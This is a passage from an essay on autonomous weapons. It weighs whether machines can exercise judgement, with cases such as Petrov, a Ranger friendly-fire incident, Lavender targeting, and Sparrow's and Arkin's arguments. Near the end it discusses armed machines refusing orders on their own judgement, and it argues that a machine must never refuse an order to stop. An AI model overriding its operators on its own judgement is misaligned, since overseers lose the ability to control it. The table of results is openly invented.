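The three reports may also not have been independent. Suppose the odds of an enemy being present started even and each independent report multiplied them by five. Three such reports would make an enemy 99.2% likely. But if the snipers and the machine-gun team took the movement to be hostile because of the intercepted messages, their reports would add no evidence, and the probability would be only 83%. A computer could correct for this only if it had a record of what each soldier had heard before he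 looked.

A rule might have helped more than judgement. A program that had every Ranger's position could have blocked fire at those positions, whatever the snipers reported. It would have failed if the positions were out of date, which can easily happen in mountains.

Petrov and Ramos were both supposed to rely on evidence that pointed to an attack, but Petrov distrusted a new machine, while Ramos trusted men he knew. Always distrusting evidence that agrees too well would also be dangerous. If the enemy really had been closing in, such distrust could have got Rangers killed.

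Ramos's prompt acceptance of responsibility is a better reason for keeping a person in charge, because a machine cannot answer to a commander or to the wounded. But a person can also be responsible for sending a machine, and requiring a person to approve each shot does not guarantee that they will use any judgement. In *AI weapons systems are already here*, Roth reports that Israeli intelligence officers approved targets in Gaza that a system called Lavender had selected, partly from patterns of phone use. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

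### Machines that compute and people who judge

Ramos's more general argument is that "AI computes; it does not judge". It has four steps:

1. Deciding whether to kill somebody in ground combat requires judgement about intent and context.
2. AI compares its inputs, such as pixels, with patterns it has learned, and produces probabilities.
3. Comparing patterns can never amount to judgement, however much data the machine has.
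4. A machine should therefore not make the decision.

The first step is largely right. Ramos gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Correctly detecting a crouching child doesn't establish which of these is true. But a robot wouldn't need to infer anyone's intentions to follow a rule against shooting people in handcuffs.

The second step fairly describes how the software works, but it doesn't establish the third, because a description of the parts rarely settles what the whole can do. For example, describing a human brain as cells passing signals to each other doesn't prove that people can't judge.

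In *Robots and respect*, Robert Sparrow (2016) defends the third step more fully. He points out that carrying a weapon does not make somebody a combatant, and that an unconscious soldier may look much like one lying in ambush. People can often tell the difference from the context and from what they expect others to do. Sparrow found it difficult to imagine a computer doing so without human-level general intelligence. He wrote before AI models could discuss a photograph in words, so that difficulty is now weaker evidence of what computers can do. But a model that can explain the difference between a wounded soldier and an ambusher may still fail to see it in a dark, blurred image.

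Sparrow also argues that ethical reasoning depends on understanding what an action means. Rules can distinguish murder from other killings, but in his view they cannot capture why murder is a great evil, because that depends on a wider network of moral and emotional responses. He concludes that a machine could behave ethically only if it became a full moral agent.

The fourth step also depends on people judging well in these conditions, and Ramos's own firefight is evidence against relying on that. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is less clutter. Even there, the task is harder than he suggests. The Vincennes shot down an airliner and a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado jet, both in fairly open sky.

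### Measuring judgement by behaviour

A critic of Ramos's argument can reply that judgement should be measured by what a person or machine does in unfamiliar cases, not by the process behind it. The definition at the start of this section allows such a test. Testers would prepare pairs of situations that both meet the written conditions for firing. In one, a real attacker has met them, so the rule fits. In the other, something harmless has met them in a way the rule's writers did not foresee.

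The table gives invented results for 100 such pairs.

| Shooter | Holds fire or asks when the rule doesn't fit | Fires when the rule fits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every rule | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Doubts everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Holds fire half the time at random | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Recognises many misfits | 70 | 90 | 160 |

Anyone who can't tell the two kinds of case apart will score about 100 in total, however eager or reluctant they are to shoot. A higher total is evidence of judgement. The test also shows that one famous case can prove little. Petrov passed a trial in which the rule did not fit, but an officer who never believed the computer would have passed it too.

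The testers could then change one detail at a time. If the boy in a scene is holding a ball, replacing it with a pistol should affect the machine's decision, while changing the colour of his jacket should not. This would help to distinguish a machine that held fire for a good reason from one that was lucky, and human guards should take the same test.

Sparrow would probably not be satisfied, because he calls it a form of behaviourism to think that good behaviour is enough. For a bystander, though, the shooter's behaviour matters more than whether the shooter understands it. Understanding still matters as evidence of how the shooter will behave outside the test. Somebody who understands why it is terrible to shoot a child will probably apply that understanding in untested situations. Testers of a machine have only its results and whatever they can learn about how it reached them. They would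 also need new cases for every test, because a published case can end up in the training data and stop being unfamiliar.

Sparrow raises a related problem for machines that refer doubtful cases to a person. He argues that if we can't trust a machine to make ethical judgements, we can't trust it to recognise when its judgements are unreliable. That is too strong as a general rule. A person who can't read a piece of handwriting can still tell that it is illegible, and a robot can measure that its camera image is too dark. But his point does apply when the machine detects nothing unusual and so doesn't refer the case.

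### What a machine would need to ask the boy in Chicago

The Chicago shooting would be a hard test. A machine would first have to recognise that the boy's fireworks could have caused both the gunshot alert and the bang. It should also have been watching before the bang, because a gunman planning to attack the police would be unlikely to play basketball in the minutes before they arrived. After the bang, it would have to look for other signs of a shot, such as a gun in the boy's hand, an arm pointing towards the officers or a bullet striking something. Petrov reasoned similarly when he asked why a real attack would consist of five missiles.

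The machine could also use a question or instruction that an attacker and a harmless person would probably respond to differently. "Are you a gunman?" is useless because both would say no. "Show me your hands" is better because a boy with a basketball can comply without revealing a weapon, while a man with a pistol can't. The machine would then have to give the person time to respond.

An armed machine might still misinterpret the boy's reaction. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) warns that people may not know how to behave in front of such a machine, and that it might misread their fear as a threat. A program trained on how people react to police officers might have learned that running away, as the boy did at first, is suspicious. Its training data might include no examples of how teenagers react to robots.

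Now that the shooting has happened, designers could turn every item in this list into a rule. The test should therefore be whether a machine would work out what to look for if nobody had told it about fireworks. Current vision-language models could take this test without controlling a weapon. Testers would show them staged scenes up to the moment of the bang and make them choose between firing, holding fire and asking a question. The test would need a strict time limit, because a good answer after ten seconds may be too late.

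The experiments with AI models in the previous section, on combining reports and answering questions about videos, are only indirect evidence about this, because neither required a decision about using force. A model that did well on them might still fail to cope with an ambiguous threat a few metres away, though a low score would be a reason not to try it in that situation.

### Removing compassion along with fear

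Arkin argues for armed machines partly because they can be built without emotions that cloud judgement. Human Rights Watch objects that they would also lack compassion, which can stop people from killing. Common Dreams quotes a 2025 passage describing compassion as an emotion that "can generate restraint to violence". Human Rights Watch adds that relating to a suspect as a fellow human being helps police officers read his intentions, and that a machine could not talk to him well enough to calm the situation.

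One reply is that designers can program the restraint without the feeling. A robot could have a much higher firing threshold for anyone who looks like a child, for example. Compassion is also selective, and concern for one person can make it easier to shoot another. The sergeant in Florida fired at a handcuffed man because she wanted to protect a colleague she cared about.

A machine may not need emotions to predict them, either, because predicting an emotion and having it are different abilities. Human Rights Watch suggests that a system without emotions could not foresee how people will feel or act, but testers can measure whether a machine predicts fear well enough.

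The objection is stronger when the shooter has time and the rules permit the shot. A soldier who sees an enemy crying over a dead friend may decide not to fire, even though he legally could. Arkin's robot would fire if every condition were met. Programmers could add an exception for that scene, but compassion can also stop a soldier from firing in situations nobody listed. Compassion has less opportunity to help when a soldier has only a second to decide after a loud bang. Robots without emotion might therefore make fewer panic errors but kill more people whom a human would have spared.

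Human Rights Watch acknowledges that soldiers and police officers also violate people's rights, sometimes egregiously, but replies that people can also uphold those rights and do so every day. This is true, but it doesn't show whether people or armed machines would kill fewer harmless people.

### Accuracy without respect

Some opponents would reject autonomous weapons even if they never hit the wrong person. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of 'moral red line' on killer robots* (2026), in August 2026 the heads of the United Nations and the Red Cross described machines autonomously targeting humans as a moral red line. Human Rights Watch says its concern about dignity would remain even without errors.

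Sparrow tries to explain why, starting from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that whatever we intentionally do to another person, even in war, must be aimed at him as a subject. On this view, a soldier may kill an enemy but must recognise him as a person and consider whether he is a permissible target. When a robot selects the target, no person does this, and in a sense nobody decides that this particular human being should die.

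Sparrow then points out a problem with his own argument, which treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is only a tool, the relationship that matters is between its victims and the officer who sent it. An officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away doesn't know whom it will kill either, and the laws of war have not ruled out such missiles.

Sparrow therefore falls back on the weaker claim that what counts as respect depends partly on what people in a society understand an action to express. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead no suffering, but it is still a war crime because it expresses contempt for them. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong hostility to robots killing people, and he interprets this hostility as a belief that such killing treats human beings like vermin. He thinks that is enough to justify working for a ban.

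This version has weaknesses besides the one Sparrow acknowledges. The people surveyed may have disliked such robots because they expected them to make mistakes, in which case the survey is weak evidence of what they would think of accurate ones. Their attitudes could also change if armies used the weapons for years. And it is hard to tell a family that they should accept a greater risk of being shot by a frightened soldier so that the person who shoots them shows respect.

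Sparrow argues that it is not enough for a machine to beat the average soldier, because the standard for deliberate or negligent killing of civilians should be perfection. Soldiers who kill two civilians in this way for every ten enemies cannot defend themselves by saying that others kill three. This is convincing for deliberate killings, which a person can always avoid. But nobody can avoid every honest mistake on ambiguous evidence, so the comparison with people remains relevant to errors such as mistaking a firework for a gunshot. Even so, an army that deploys a machine knowing how often it will shoot harmless people is making a choice in advance, which is harder to excuse than one officer's panic.

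### Refusing an order

Soldiers sometimes prevent killing by refusing to take part. Roth describes how the Egyptian army made clear in 2011 that it would not fire on the protesters who wanted President Hosni Mubarak to leave office. That made his fall certain, and Roth thinks Mubarak might have stayed in power if he could have sent armed robots instead.

A machine can already refuse in a limited sense, as Arkin's ethical governor does when it blocks a shot that breaks a rule. The same design could block fire at unarmed crowds. But a ruler who wants to shoot protesters would buy robots without that rule or have it removed. He would have to persuade or replace thousands of reluctant soldiers in an army, while a single software update could remove the rule from a whole fleet of identical robots.

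Giving machines a broader power to disobey, based on their own judgement, would make them less predictable for everybody. The kind of judgement that led Petrov to reject a false alarm could lead a machine to reject a correct instruction. Under the safest arrangement, the machine may refuse to fire, but it may never refuse an order to stop, and it may never fire because it judges its orders too cautious.

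Refusing to fire can also endanger the people a robot is protecting. An attacker who knew that it would not shoot into a crowd could hide in one. A robot designed to treat its alarm as possibly false, as Petrov did, might also stand still during a real attack. If Podvig is right, Petrov's doubt was less dangerous than it seemed, because Soviet forces could wait for proof and still respond. People facing a gunman can't wait in the same way, so the robot's designers would have to decide how much doubt should stop it from acting.
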